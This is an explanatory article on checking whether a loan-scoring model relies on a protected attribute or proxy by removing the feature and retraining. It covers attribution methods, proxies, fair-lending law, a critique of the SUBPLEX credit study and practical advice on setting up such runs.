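# Testing whether a model relies on a bias or proxy feature by removing it and retraining

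## The question the test asks and the terms it needs

A lender may suspect that its machine-learning model for scoring loan applications uses a feature it should not use, such as the applicant's sex or a ZIP code that stands in for race. A common way to check is to replace that column of the data with random numbers, retrain the model, and compare the two models. The comparison usually covers how much each feature seems to contribute to the predictions and how the models treat particular groups of applicants. Neither large nor small changes directly show whether the old model depended on the suspected feature, because retraining produces a second model, which may use correlated features that the first one never used.

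### Features, proxies and groups

A feature is one column of the data, recording one kind of fact about every case, such as income, number of late payments, or years at the current address. Training turns past cases with known outcomes into a model. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions as close as possible to the recorded outcomes, and the remaining error is called the loss. In a linear model, the simplest kind, the internal numbers are coefficients. The model multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training can give weight to any column that lowers the loss, whether or not using that column is legitimate.

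The suspected feature is the input whose influence the lender wants to test. The original model is the one the lender trained on the unaltered data, and the lender's question is about that model. The retrained model is the one the lender gets by removing or overwriting the suspected feature and running the training procedure again from scratch.

The suspected feature is often a protected attribute, a characteristic that the law forbids a decision-maker to use against people. For American credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of certain consumer-credit rights. Of these, a credit-scoring system may use only age, provided it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them.

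A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples from lending, and adds that length of credit history, a useful predictor of repayment, could also be a proxy for age. Some features act as a proxy only in combination. For example, a person's whole browsing history may reveal their gender even if no single website in it does.

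A subpopulation is any subset of cases that someone examines separately. It can be chosen by an attribute, such as all applicants under 25, or by grouping cases whose explanations are similar. A group of cases with similar explanations is an attribution cluster, and it need not match any demographic group. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) uses "subpopulation" in this second sense.

### Attributions

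An attribution is a number meant to express how much a feature contributed to one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the full set of these numbers as credit or blame for the prediction, divided among the features. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for producing them.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one applicant's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the real record. The simple model's coefficients are the attributions. SHAP uses cooperative game theory and treats the features as players who jointly produce the prediction. It measures how much the expected prediction changes when a feature's value becomes known, repeats this for every combination of other features that might already be known, and takes a weighted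 average of the changes.

For a linear model the SHAP calculation collapses into a short formula, which appears in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP:

attribution of feature j = wⱼ × (xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

Here wⱼ is the feature's coefficient, xⱼ its value for this applicant and E[xⱼ] its mean. Before the feature's value is known, the best stand-in is the mean, which contributes wⱼE[xⱼ] to the prediction. Once the value is known, the feature contributes wⱼxⱼ. In a linear model, the difference is the same whatever else is known, so it is the feature's attribution. Suppose a model gives income, in thousands of dollars, a coefficient of 0.02, and the mean income is 50. An applicant who earns 80 gets an attribution of 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 for income. An applicant who earns 50 gets zero, although the model uses the same coefficient for both. A single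 small attribution is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores a feature.

The formula assumes that the features are independent of one another, which matters a good deal for proxies. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the formula under that assumption and derives a different starting point for when it fails. The difficulty is defining what it means for a feature to be unknown. The marginal version of SHAP replaces an unknown feature with values drawn from the whole data set, while the conditional version uses only values that plausibly go with the features already known. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the features are mutually independent. For a linear model, the marginal version follows the formula even when features are correlated, so a feature with a coefficient of zero always gets an attribution of zero. The conditional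 version can give that feature a sizeable attribution, because its value is a clue to another feature that the model does use.

Different attribution methods can also give very different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A lender who compares attributions before and after retraining therefore needs to use the same method and settings both times.

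### Three questions that the test tends to merge

A lender who overwrites a column and trains again might want to know any of these:

- Does this trained model use the feature?
- Does the training procedure need the feature in order to predict accurately?
- Do the remaining data still carry the feature's information?

Each can have a different answer from the others, and each calls for a different measurement.

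Reliance is a property of a particular trained model. The model relies on a feature if its outputs change when that feature changes and the other inputs stay the same. A fixed-model test checks for this directly by altering the feature's values and querying the original model again, without retraining it. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines model reliance as the model's expected loss after scrambling the feature, divided by its expected loss on the intact data. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that the loss doesn't change.

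Their ratio is narrower than reliance as just defined, because it reflects only changes that affect accuracy. If a model adds a small multiple of a purely random column to every score, scrambling that column replaces one set of meaningless numbers with another. The expected loss stays the same and the ratio is 1, even though individual applicants' scores change. A lender worried about how its model treats people would look at those changes.

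**Need.** To find out whether training needs the feature, the tester runs the training procedure twice, once with the feature and once without it, and compares the two losses. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for such measurements, give the standard version, leave-one-covariate-out:

importance of feature j = expected loss of the model trained without j − expected loss of the model trained with j

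A retraining test has the same structure, although it may compare attributions and subpopulations as well as losses. Fisher and colleagues call the quantity that compares losses algorithm reliance, because the two models share a fitting algorithm. They note that it depends on both models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the feature.

A model can rely on a feature that the training procedure does not need. If two columns record nearly the same thing, a model may rely entirely on one of them, yet retraining without that column will barely reduce accuracy because the new model can use the other. Fisher and colleagues place this within a wider pattern called the Rashomon effect, in which many models may fit the same data almost equally well while relying on entirely different features. The name comes from the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of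 one event.

Burk and colleagues also distinguish the learning procedure from the true relationship in the population, which no one observes directly and which a fitted model may get wrong. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) reports a simulation in which a feature's importance to the model agreed with its importance in the population when the fitted model had the correct mathematical form. When the tester fitted a plain linear model to nonlinear data, the two could differ materially. So even a clear result about one model does not by itself establish what is true of the population. *Null importance* (2026) reasonably suggests that importance methods that disagree may be measuring different things. Its example is a relevant feature that scores low because other variables duplicate its information.

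**Remaining information.** Whether the other columns still carry the suspected feature's information depends only on the data, so a tester can check this without looking at any lending model. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) train a separate classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other columns. They score the classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the remaining columns identify the group perfectly.

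An overall score of this kind can miss a small pocket of strong information. Sharma's example is a yes-or-no column that is "no" for everyone outside the group and "yes" for a few people inside it. The column reveals little about most people's membership, but a flexible model can use it to identify those few members. Sharma therefore looks for the most revealing range of values in each feature, and flags the feature if the share of group members among people in that range reaches a threshold. The threshold has to depend on the size of the group. Under a flat 95 percent threshold, a value would have to be 19 times as common among members as among non-members to be flagged if the group made up half the population, and about 614 times as common if it made up 3 percent. The test would then almost never flag proxies for small minorities.

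A model may not use all the information available to it. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) base their legal analysis in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* on this point, using terms from *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022). Proxy capacity is the extent to which someone could recreate the protected attribute from the proxy. Proxy use is the extent to which the proxy drives the model's predictions. In their example, an algorithm could very likely predict skin color from a set of face photographs, but a system built on those photographs does not necessarily exploit that capacity to anyone's disadvantage.

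The legal consequences of these findings differ by jurisdiction. Weerts and colleagues argue that an algorithm directly discriminates under EU law, with no need to show intent, when it treats someone less favorably based on a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. A claimant making this argument needs to show both capacity and use. In the United States, the CFPB rule of April 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its disproportionate results. The rule now covers neutral criteria only when they function as proxies designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people on a protected basis. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change in October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair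 Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing them.

### Why deleting the attribute does not remove its information

The simplest precaution is to keep protected attributes out of the model, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. Under the usual definition, given by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a model counts as fair if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes. As *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) observes, any model whose inputs omit the attribute meets this definition, including one whose inputs contain a near-perfect copy under another name.

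Deleting an attribute's column leaves the other columns unchanged. If ZIP code, surname and occupation together identified most applicants' ethnicity before the deletion, they still do afterwards. Ceccon and colleagues describe such an attribute as redundantly encoded in the other features. Training without the attribute doesn't discourage the model from using that encoding, because training still minimizes loss using the remaining columns. Weerts and colleagues note that where the outcome itself is associated with the attribute, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association.

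How much this matters depends on the data. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) found that unawareness outperformed explicit fairness interventions on simulated loan applications. One of the paper's explanations is that protected attributes may have had weaker links to the other features in the simulation than they have in real life. This is plausible, so the result is a poor guide to real portfolios.

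Excluding protected attributes can also cause harm. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of lending by a financial-technology company, discusses the case of a model without race or gender as inputs whose risk estimates are systematically off for some groups. Adding these attributes would be one statistical way to correct the error, but US law forbids it. A lender can therefore comply with the ban without knowing what its other columns reveal about these attributes or whether its scores are equally accurate across groups.

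### The loan example

Real credit data make it hard to tell whether a test has given the right answer, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. A small artificial data set avoids the problem. It has three features and an outcome:

- Z is a group marker. It equals +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- P is a feature correlated with the group: P = 0.9 Z + noise. The noise has mean 0 and variance 0.19 and is independent of everything else, which gives P a variance of 0.81 + 0.19 = 1.
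- L is a legitimate feature with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of both Z and P.
- The outcome is Y = Z + L + noise, where this second noise term has mean 0 and is independent of all three features.

Y might be a measure of how well a loan performed, with higher values better. P could be an index of the applicant's neighborhood, and L a measure of past repayment. The original model is

f(Z, P, L) = Z + L

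so the coefficients are 1 for Z, 0 for P and 1 for L. A model with access to all three columns has no reason to do anything else. Once Z is known, all that P adds is its own noise, and that noise has no connection to the outcome.

Ceccon and colleagues construct the same kind of proxy as P in their experiments by adding random noise to a protected attribute, and they make the proxy stronger by reducing the noise. In the loan example, the correlation between Z and P is 0.9, so P is a strong but imperfect proxy. The independence of L is a simplification, since real measures of creditworthiness, including credit scores, often differ between groups. Lenders and regulators have generally accepted credit scores despite these differences.

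If Z stood for race or sex, an American lender could not lawfully build this model. The example includes Z as an input to make the facts easy to see, but the same arithmetic applies when Z is any other column that a lender distrusts. The original model relies on Z and not on P, although P carries much of the information in Z in this data. Anyone who overwrites Z, retrains, and concludes that the original model used P is therefore wrong.

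## The credit-scoring study in which the procedure was described

SUBPLEX is a visual tool for examining thousands of attributions at once. Researchers at New York University, Capital One and the University of São Paulo developed it during a year of work with model developers at a retail finance institution. In their 2020 preprint, Chan and colleagues demonstrate it in three use cases on one credit dataset. In the second use case, an expert overwrites a model's most important features with random numbers, retrains the model and examines how the attributions changed.

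Each use case serves one of the developers' goals. They wanted to know how a model explains different groups of customers, what it learns once its "bias features" are removed, and whether spurious information affects it. "Bias" here covers unfairness, but also any feature so dominant that it may reduce the diversity of customers who get credit. The preprint's example is the number of mortgages a customer holds. The developers wanted to see which features would matter most without it, partly to get ideas for future financial products. Retraining is a sensible way to find that out, but whether a lender's existing model relied on the mortgage count is a different question.

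### How the tool forms its clusters

SUBPLEX starts from a table of attributions, with one row per applicant and one column per feature. It compresses the table with principal component analysis, which replaces the many columns with a few combinations of them that preserve as much of the variation as possible. K-means then divides the applicants into as many clusters as the user asks for, putting each applicant in the cluster whose average is closest. For each cluster, the tool shows the average attribution of each feature as a bar and the individual values as a histogram.

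Chan and colleagues checked the compression step on 10,000 artificial cases. Feature A alone revealed the correct class for half of them, and feature B for the other half. They computed LIME attributions for a model that was almost always right, then added between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of noise. K-means became much worse at recovering the two halves without compression but stayed accurate with it. This shows that the method can find two sharply different groups where they exist, but k-means will also return two clusters from data that contain no such division.

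Clustering can also miss existing groups. In the version of their paper published in 2022, Chan and colleagues trained a model on wine data. SHAP showed three groups of explanations, but automatic clustering of the LIME attributions showed no clear groups. The three groups appeared only after a user told the tool to give extra weight to features related to proline, an amino acid that the model mainly used.

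The tool also draws each applicant as a dot on a map, where nearby dots have similar attributions. The drawing method in the 2020 preprint takes the clusters as an input. It positions the dots relative to a few control points, gives 30 percent more weight to control points from a dot's own cluster, and shrinks the distances within each cluster by 30 percent. Part of any visible gap between clusters therefore comes from the drawing method.

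### Overwriting the important features

The data come from a 2018 challenge by the credit-scoring company FICO and cover applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured by the borrower's house. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports 10,459 applications and 23 features for the same data. Chan and colleagues report 6,600 applicants and 37 features without explaining either figure. They trained a neural network on what they call the application result, accept or reject, but the outcome in FICO's data is repayment, so the network's "decisions" are predictions about repayment. A tutorial for the software toolkit AI Explainability 360 reproduces the data dictionary, in which "bad" means that the applicant fell at least 90 days behind at some point in the account's first 24 months.

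In the first use case, the expert clustered the attributions of the original model. One cluster had no significant attributions at all. The expert took these to be applicants whom the explanation method could not easily explain, and removed them as a matter of data cleaning. The remaining applicants fell into five groups, with high attributions on these features:

- months since the last credit inquiry, and the number of accounts ever 60 days overdue
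- the average age of the applicant's accounts
- an external risk estimate, which combines several risk markers into one score
- "unknown delinquency" as the applicant's worst delinquency in the past 12 months
- "30 days delinquent" as the worst delinquency in the past 12 months

For the second use case, the expert replaced the values of these important features with random numbers and retrained the network. Chan and colleagues state that the attributions of the overwritten features then become negligible. After some experimenting, the expert settled on two clusters, which separated clearly on the map. In one cluster, two columns labeled "current and never delinquent" had high attributions. The first covers the past 12 months and the second covers the applicant's whole history. The other cluster, about two-thirds of the applicants, had no significant attributions.

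The expert concluded that the retrained model made no consistent decisions about those two-thirds, and that it judged the rest by their clean delinquency record. The expert also inferred that, before the features were overwritten, the model had used them to judge customers without a clean record.

### Whether the model had become inconsistent

The first conclusion goes well beyond what the attributions show. Under the linear formula in the previous section, an applicant's attributions add up to the difference between that applicant's score and the average score. Applicants with scores near the average can therefore have small attributions for every feature, even if the model applies the same rule to all applicants. Attributions can also be small because many features share the credit. If a score is 0.74 above the average and two features share the credit equally, each gets 0.37. If all 37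 features share it equally, each gets 0.02, and none stands out on a bar chart.

The clean-record columns could even have produced both clusters by themselves. Suppose that a third of applicants have a clean record, coded as 1, and the others are coded as 0. The column's mean is then 1/3. If a linear model gives the column a coefficient of 0.9, the attributions are:

- with a clean record: 0.9 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.6
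- without one: 0.9 × (0 − 1/3) = −0.3

The model applies the same rule to everyone, yet the attribution is twice as large in the smaller group. This is only an illustration, because the expert's network was not linear and the real share of clean records may be different. But it shows how a model that applies one rule consistently can produce a large cluster with weak attributions and a small cluster with strong ones.

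Averaging within a cluster can also hide a feature. If a feature raises half the scores in a cluster by 0.5 and lowers the rest by 0.5, its average attribution is zero and its bar disappears. The histograms would show this, but Chan and colleagues do not discuss them for the larger cluster.

A cluster without significant attributions had also appeared in the first use case, before the expert overwrote anything. The expert attributed that cluster to the explanation method, and the one in the second use case to the model. The preprint does not give the size of the earlier cluster or how many of its members reappeared in the later one, so it is unclear whether overwriting the features created the later cluster, enlarged it or left it in place. Missing data may also be part of the explanation. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski, in *Heloc credits*, divided the same FICO data into three clusters with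 k-means and found that one of them contained many special or missing values.

The third use case somewhat supports the expert's reading. The expert added columns of random values to the data before training the network. Attributions on these columns were low in clusters with a clear rationale and somewhat higher in clusters without one. A model that scores some applicants partly on noise may well treat them inconsistently. However, the same pattern would appear if the explanation method produced noisy attributions when the real features had little influence.

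The expert could have tested the conclusion more directly, because the data record whether each applicant repaid. In the cleaned copy of the data, OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023), the more common outcome accounts for 52 percent of cases, so a model that always predicts it is right 52 percent of the time. AI Explainability 360 reports 69.7 percent accuracy on unseen cases for a simple rule that uses only the external risk estimate and the number of satisfactory accounts, and 72.6 percent for a more elaborate model. The expert could have compared the retrained network's accuracy within the larger cluster with the share of the more common outcome there. If the accuracy was clearly higher, the network had found a systematic pattern that did not show up in the attributions. If it was no higher, the expert was probably right that the network had little useful information. Retraining several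 times and checking whether the same applicants received the same predictions would have tested consistency in the ordinary sense.

### How much of the delinquency record the expert removed

The network's 37 features were almost certainly the dataset's 23 features, with the two categorical ones split into several columns each. OpenML lists 21 numeric features and two categorical ones, which have nine and seven possible values. One-hot encoding, a common way to prepare categorical features for a network, gives each value its own yes-or-no column, which would give 21 + 9 + 7 = 37 columns. *TIP* (2017), a paper on interpretability, describes encoding the FICO data this way.

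"Unknown delinquency", "30 days delinquent" and "current and never delinquent" are columns for values of one feature, the worst delinquency in the past 12 months. The first two were among the important columns in the first use case, and the third became one of the two leading columns after retraining. If the expert had overwritten the whole feature, the third column would have held random numbers, and its high attributions would have been a sign that something had gone wrong. More likely, the expert overwrote only two of the feature's nine columns.

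In that case the network lost very little information. Each applicant has a "yes" in exactly one of the nine columns, so an applicant with "no" in all seven intact columns must belong to one of the two overwritten categories. The columns no longer distinguished those two categories from each other, but they still held everything else the feature recorded.

Other features repeat much of the same information. The FICO data also include the worst delinquency ever, the percentage of accounts never delinquent, the number of accounts ever 90 days overdue and the months since the last delinquency. In one sample record in the AI Explainability 360 tutorial, 100 percent of accounts were never delinquent, no account was ever 60 or 90 days overdue, the value for months since the last delinquency is missing, and both worst-delinquency features have their most favorable value. The missing value is also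 informative, since *TIP* explains that the special code −7 can mean that an applicant has no delinquencies.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, use two duplicate delinquency indicators as their example of columns that each appear worthless when measured alone. They group fields that need to be interpreted together, such as a credit card's limit, balance and utilization, into one block. A tester would need to overwrite all the delinquency columns as a block to learn what the network would do without delinquency information.

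The external risk estimate may have been recoverable as well. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski found that the other features could predict it with an average error of 5.5 percent. The expert had overwritten some of those features too, so the network may have recovered the estimate less accurately than that.

They also ran a similar retraining test in which they dropped only the risk estimate. They trained one model with it and one without it, both using XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values. In the first model, the risk estimate scored 0.0857, about nine times as much as the next feature. In the second, the top feature scored 0.0250, followed by the percentage of accounts never delinquent (0.0168) and the months since the last delinquency (0.0130).

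Delinquency history thus became prominent in both studies once the dominant features were removed, which is a plausible answer to what a model learns next. In the SUBPLEX case, though, the original model already used part of that history, so the clean-record cluster is hardly a new rationale. The cluster is also weak evidence for the expert's inference about customers without a clean record. Examining the original model's attributions for those customers, which were already available, would have been a more direct check.

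### What the interviewed data scientists saw

Chan and colleagues also interviewed five data scientists with between three months and five years of experience building models. Each spent an hour with the tool and the credit data. In one or two subpopulations, the interviewees noticed surprisingly high attributions on features that the developers had permuted. Permuting a column shuffles its existing values among the applicants, but the description of the second use case mentions random numbers. The preprint does not make clear whether the two descriptions refer to the same run. If they do, the observation contradicts the statement that attributions on the overwritten features become negligible.

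The interviewees raised three possible causes. The model might have overfitted, memorizing accidental patterns in its training cases. Data might have leaked, so that a supposedly meaningless column still carried information about the outcome. Or the explanation method might not have produced legitimate explanations.

A tester could fairly easily tell whether overfitting, a leak or the explanation method caused the scrambled column's high attributions. Overfitting makes the network more accurate on training cases than on unseen ones. With a leak, the scrambled column would improve predictions even for unseen cases. To check the explanation method, the tester could run a fixed-model test on the scrambled column. If the network's scores barely change, the high attributions are an artifact of the method.

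Chan and colleagues do not report any of these checks. Their 6,600 applicants are close to two-thirds of the 9,871 records in the cleaned FICO data, a normal share for a training set. If these applicants are the training set, the attributions describe cases the network was trained on, and overfitting becomes a more serious possibility.

### Gaps, stated limits and the published version

The preprint gives no accuracy figures for the network before or after the overwriting. It describes no repeated runs with new random numbers or starting weights, so a reader cannot judge how much the clusters would change by chance. It does not state which distribution the random numbers came from, exactly which columns the expert overwrote, or which attribution method produced the credit results. It also does not compare demographic groups, which would have been impossible with the FICO data because they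 contain no fields for race, sex or age.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested the tool on only one real data set, it handles only numerical data, and they ran no quantitative study of how well people perform with it. They used the interviews to gather general impressions and do not claim to have measured the tool's effectiveness. Some data scientists found the map confusing, and one of their first questions was where its axes were.

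The exercise worked well as exploration. Each round of clustering and drawing took about three seconds, so the expert could try many groupings. The exercise identified what might be the next most useful information, and it produced two sets of applicants that the expert saved for further experiments. The interviews are perhaps better evidence of the tool's value, because within an hour people who had not built the model were questioning it, the data and the explanation method.

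The version that Chan and colleagues published in 2022 omits the overwrite-and-retrain use case. Its credit example uses a different kind of model, a support vector machine with a reported test accuracy of 73.6 percent, and the named attribution method is SHAP. The published version is also more careful about bias. In a second example, the tool shows that the word "woman" strongly influenced how a language model rated the sentiment of some tweets. The word appeared in only about 50 tweets and was extremely important in 10 of them. Chan and colleagues considered the sample too small to conclude that the model had learned a bias, and called for more inspection.

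## Setting up the runs: replacement values, repeats and controls

A tester who repeats the SUBPLEX exercise has to decide the details missing from its description before the first run. The choice of columns, the source of the random numbers and chance variation in a single training run can each create a difference between the two models that is unrelated to the suspected feature.

### The procedure in order

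1. Decide what to compare, such as the loss, the gap in average score between two groups, or the average size of each feature's attributions. A tester who chooses afterwards from dozens of numbers will usually find some that moved by chance.
2. List every column that holds the suspected feature, including one-hot columns and columns computed from it. Any column left in place may still carry the information.
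3. Split the data into training rows and test rows, and keep the same split for both models, so that they face the same applicants.
4. Choose a replacement for the feature's values and apply it to the training rows and the test rows alike.
5. Train several models on the unaltered data and several on the altered data, with the same settings. Change only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the cases.
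6. Run controls with known answers, to check that the procedure can tell an effect from no effect.
7. Compare the difference between the two sets of models with the spread within each set.

The lender's current model is only one possible result of training on the unaltered data. Step 5 trains others on the same data with different seeds, and how much they differ shows how much the model's behavior depends on the seed.

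### Four ways to remove a feature

| Method | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random numbers | The number of inputs | The feature's own distribution, and its links to the outcome and the other features |
| Permutation of the feature's own values | The number of inputs and the feature's own distribution | Its links to the outcome and the other features |
| Draws conditional on the other features | The number of inputs, the feature's own distribution and its links to the other features | Only the information that the other features lack |
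| Deletion of the column | The other columns | The whole column, so the model has one input fewer |

All four leave the other columns as they were, so in the loan example P still carries its information about Z.

**Fresh random numbers** are the crudest replacement. In the loan example, Z is always +1 or −1. If the tester overwrites it with draws from a normal distribution, nearly every applicant gets a distinct value, and a decision-tree learner handles such a column very differently from a two-valued one. The scale may also change, for instance if numbers between 0 and 1 replace incomes in dollars.

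The effect that replacement values can have is easiest to see without retraining. In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Sharpe and colleagues (2022) fed altered records to fixed networks. They replaced features with the median, random values from the feature's own distribution, or the most distant value available. For comparison, they trained a model on shuffled outcomes, which could not have learned anything real. On their synthetic data, the most distant values pushed performance below that of the shuffled-outcome model early on, while the other two replacements did not. A network that does worse than one that learned nothing is probably reacting to strange inputs as well as missing information. Retraining reduces this danger because the new model learns from the odd values, but permutation avoids it with no extra effort.

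**Permutation** leaves Z as a column of +1s and −1s in roughly equal numbers but removes its connection to P. A close variant, drawing each replacement at random from the values in the column, does the same. *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (Merrick, 2019) uses this variant for fixed-model tests. Permutation can produce unrealistic records, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. In a fixed-model test, the model has to score such records without having been trained on any like them, whereas a retrained model has been trained on them.

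**Conditional draws** avoid unrealistic records by giving each applicant a value that is plausible given their other features. One method, analyzed in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026), predicts the feature from the other columns and then adds the prediction error of another applicant chosen at random. It works if the errors do not depend on the other columns. For a categorical feature, *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) suggests estimating each category's probability with a logistic regression, and the tester can then draw from those probabilities. The prediction must not use the outcome, or the new column could carry information about the outcome that the other features lack.

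Conditional draws keep whatever the other features already reveal about the removed one. Suppose that the noise in P is normally distributed and the tester redraws each applicant's Z from its distribution given P. The redrawn value matches the real one for about 97 percent of applicants, because P nearly always reveals the group. A linear model retrained on this data still puts most of its weight on the column that replaced Z, with a coefficient of about 0.7, compared with about 0.3 for P. The redrawn column adds no information about the group beyond what P provides, but it takes only two values, and a linear model cannot produce a two-valued variable from P. Conditional draws are therefore a poor way to remove a feature's information in a retraining test, although they are useful for controls.

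**Deletion** leaves no meaningless column to pick up attributions, but it gives the two models different numbers of inputs. In a random forest, this can change how many randomly chosen columns each tree considers at a split, since that number often depends on the total. In a neural network, it reduces the number of weights in the first layer, so the same seed no longer produces the same initial weights.

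The number of inputs also affects accuracy directly. In ordinary linear regression, each useless column raises the expected squared error on new cases by about σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome and n is the number of training rows. With σ² = 1 and 1,000 rows, deleting a useless column lowers that error by about 0.001. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that two models with different inputs have different estimation errors, and these do not cancel when the tester subtracts one loss from the other. Overwriting the column instead of deleting it keeps the number of inputs equal and removes this particular bias.

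Permuting the feature's values is a sensible default for retraining, with deleting the feature as a second run. If the two results differ by more than the variation between seeds, the method of removal is affecting the outcome.

### Mistakes that spoil a run

Suppose the tester permutes Z in the training rows but forgets the test rows. The permuted column contains no useful information, but its coefficient in the retrained model will rarely be exactly zero. Suppose it is 0.03 by chance. Z still marks the real groups in the test rows, so the coefficient adds 0.03 to every score in one group and subtracts 0.03 from every score in the other, creating a spurious gap of 0.06. If the tester had permuted Z in the test rows too, the same coefficient would have added noise that averages out within each group.

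The opposite mistake, permuting Z only in the test rows, is worse. The "retrained" model is then another copy of the original, with a coefficient of 1 on Z. The original gap of 2 between the groups' average scores disappears because the scores now follow shuffled values. The tester has unknowingly run a fixed-model test and might report that retraining without Z removed the gap.

Overwriting only some of a one-hot encoded feature's columns, as the SUBPLEX expert probably did, leaves some of the feature's information in the data. Shuffling each column separately creates invalid records. If a feature had nine equally common categories, only about 39 percent of applicants would end up with exactly one "yes", and the rest would have no category or several. Hameed and colleagues recommend altering the category before encoding it, so that every record stays valid, and adding up the attributions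 of the one-hot columns to get one figure for the feature.

**Derived columns.** If the suspected feature is income, the data may also contain its logarithm, a debt-to-income ratio and a flag for missing income. The safest approach is to overwrite income in the raw data and rerun the whole data preparation, which recomputes each derived column from the new values. The new debt-to-income ratio also loses some information about debt. A tester who wants to keep that information can include debt as a separate column in both models.

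When it is unclear where the block of related columns ends, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, suggest enlarging it step by step. The tester removes the suspected feature alone, then removes it together with the column most strongly correlated with it, and so on, measuring the loss each time. A sharp rise in loss after removing another column suggests that this column had been compensating for those already removed. The column could also be important in its own right, so the tester should remove it alone as well.

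**Random draws.** Each run needs a new draw of random numbers. Over 1,000 rows, a random column has a chance correlation with the outcome of around 0.03 in either direction. If a tester saves one column and reuses it, the training is repeated but every run has the same chance correlation. If a tester overwrites two columns using the same seed, the columns may be identical.

In pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, assigning a shuffled column back to its table can also undo the shuffle, because pandas matches the values to the rows by their labels. The tester can catch this by checking that the correlation between the old and new columns is close to zero.

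Training procedures have settings, called hyperparameters, such as the depth of a tree or the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. If a lender tuned these for months on the original data and the tester retunes them only for the altered data, the comparison mixes the effect of the feature with the effect of the tuning. The tester can keep the original settings for both models, which isolates the change in the data, or tune both with the same amount of effort, which shows what the lender's whole process would produce. Tuning both is fairer to the retrained model if the original settings suited the removed feature.

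A lender comparing approval gaps should compare the original and retrained models at the same approval rate, as well as at the cutoff it would actually use, because the gap can change with the share of people approved. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used a language model to classify employment status, then switched it to a less precise number format. The share of people it selected rose from 45 to 54 percent, and the gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417, below the audit's limit of 0.05. When they made the lower-precision version select as many people as before, it failed the audit again.

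Zhang and Chu also found that, in a model that was already trained, a change in arithmetic alone flipped only about 40 of 204,204 decisions on each of two graphics processors. But they cite earlier work in which training on different hardware changed the disparities between groups, so it is worth training both models on the same kind of machine.

### Why a column of random numbers can get attributions

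A model can use a meaningless column because it is trained on a limited number of cases. With 1,000 rows, some random columns will happen to have slightly higher values for people who repaid. Giving such a column a little weight lowers the training loss, and a flexible model can fit many of these small chance patterns.

Evaluating on unseen cases helps more with measures based on loss than with ordinary attributions. The accidental pattern does not recur in the test rows, so a measure based on loss will show that the random column is useless there. An ordinary attribution measures how the model uses the column, and the model still uses it on the test rows. A positive attribution on a random column may therefore correctly describe an overfitted model.

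Decision trees are also biased toward continuous columns. A tree repeatedly divides the cases at a cutoff on one column, and a common importance score adds up how much each column's splits reduce the variance of the outcome. Among n cases, a column of continuous values offers n − 1 possible cutoffs, while a two-valued column offers one, so some cutoff on the continuous column will probably look useful by chance. Li and Melikechi (2026) proved in *Just add noise* that when no column has any connection to the outcome, the continuous columns end up with all the importance as the number of cases grows, if the trees have limited depth and do not split very small groups.

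In one of their examples, the outcome has the same structure as in the loan example. It is the sum of a two-valued column, a continuous column and noise, each with a variance of 1. The two columns contribute equally, but a fully grown tree assigns 2/3 of the importance to the continuous column and 1/3 to the two-valued one. The tree can split on the two-valued column only once, then keeps splitting on the continuous column until it has fitted all the noise. The continuous column's importance therefore includes both its own variance and the noise's, which together make up 2/3 of the total.

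When the learner is a tree, a good reason to permute Z instead of overwriting it with continuous numbers is that the continuous replacement would have many more chances to fit noise than the real Z had. The bias toward features with many values can also hide a suspected feature in the original model. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) warns that a tester who ranks features by the tree's importance score might think gender is unimportant compared with age, simply because age has more values.

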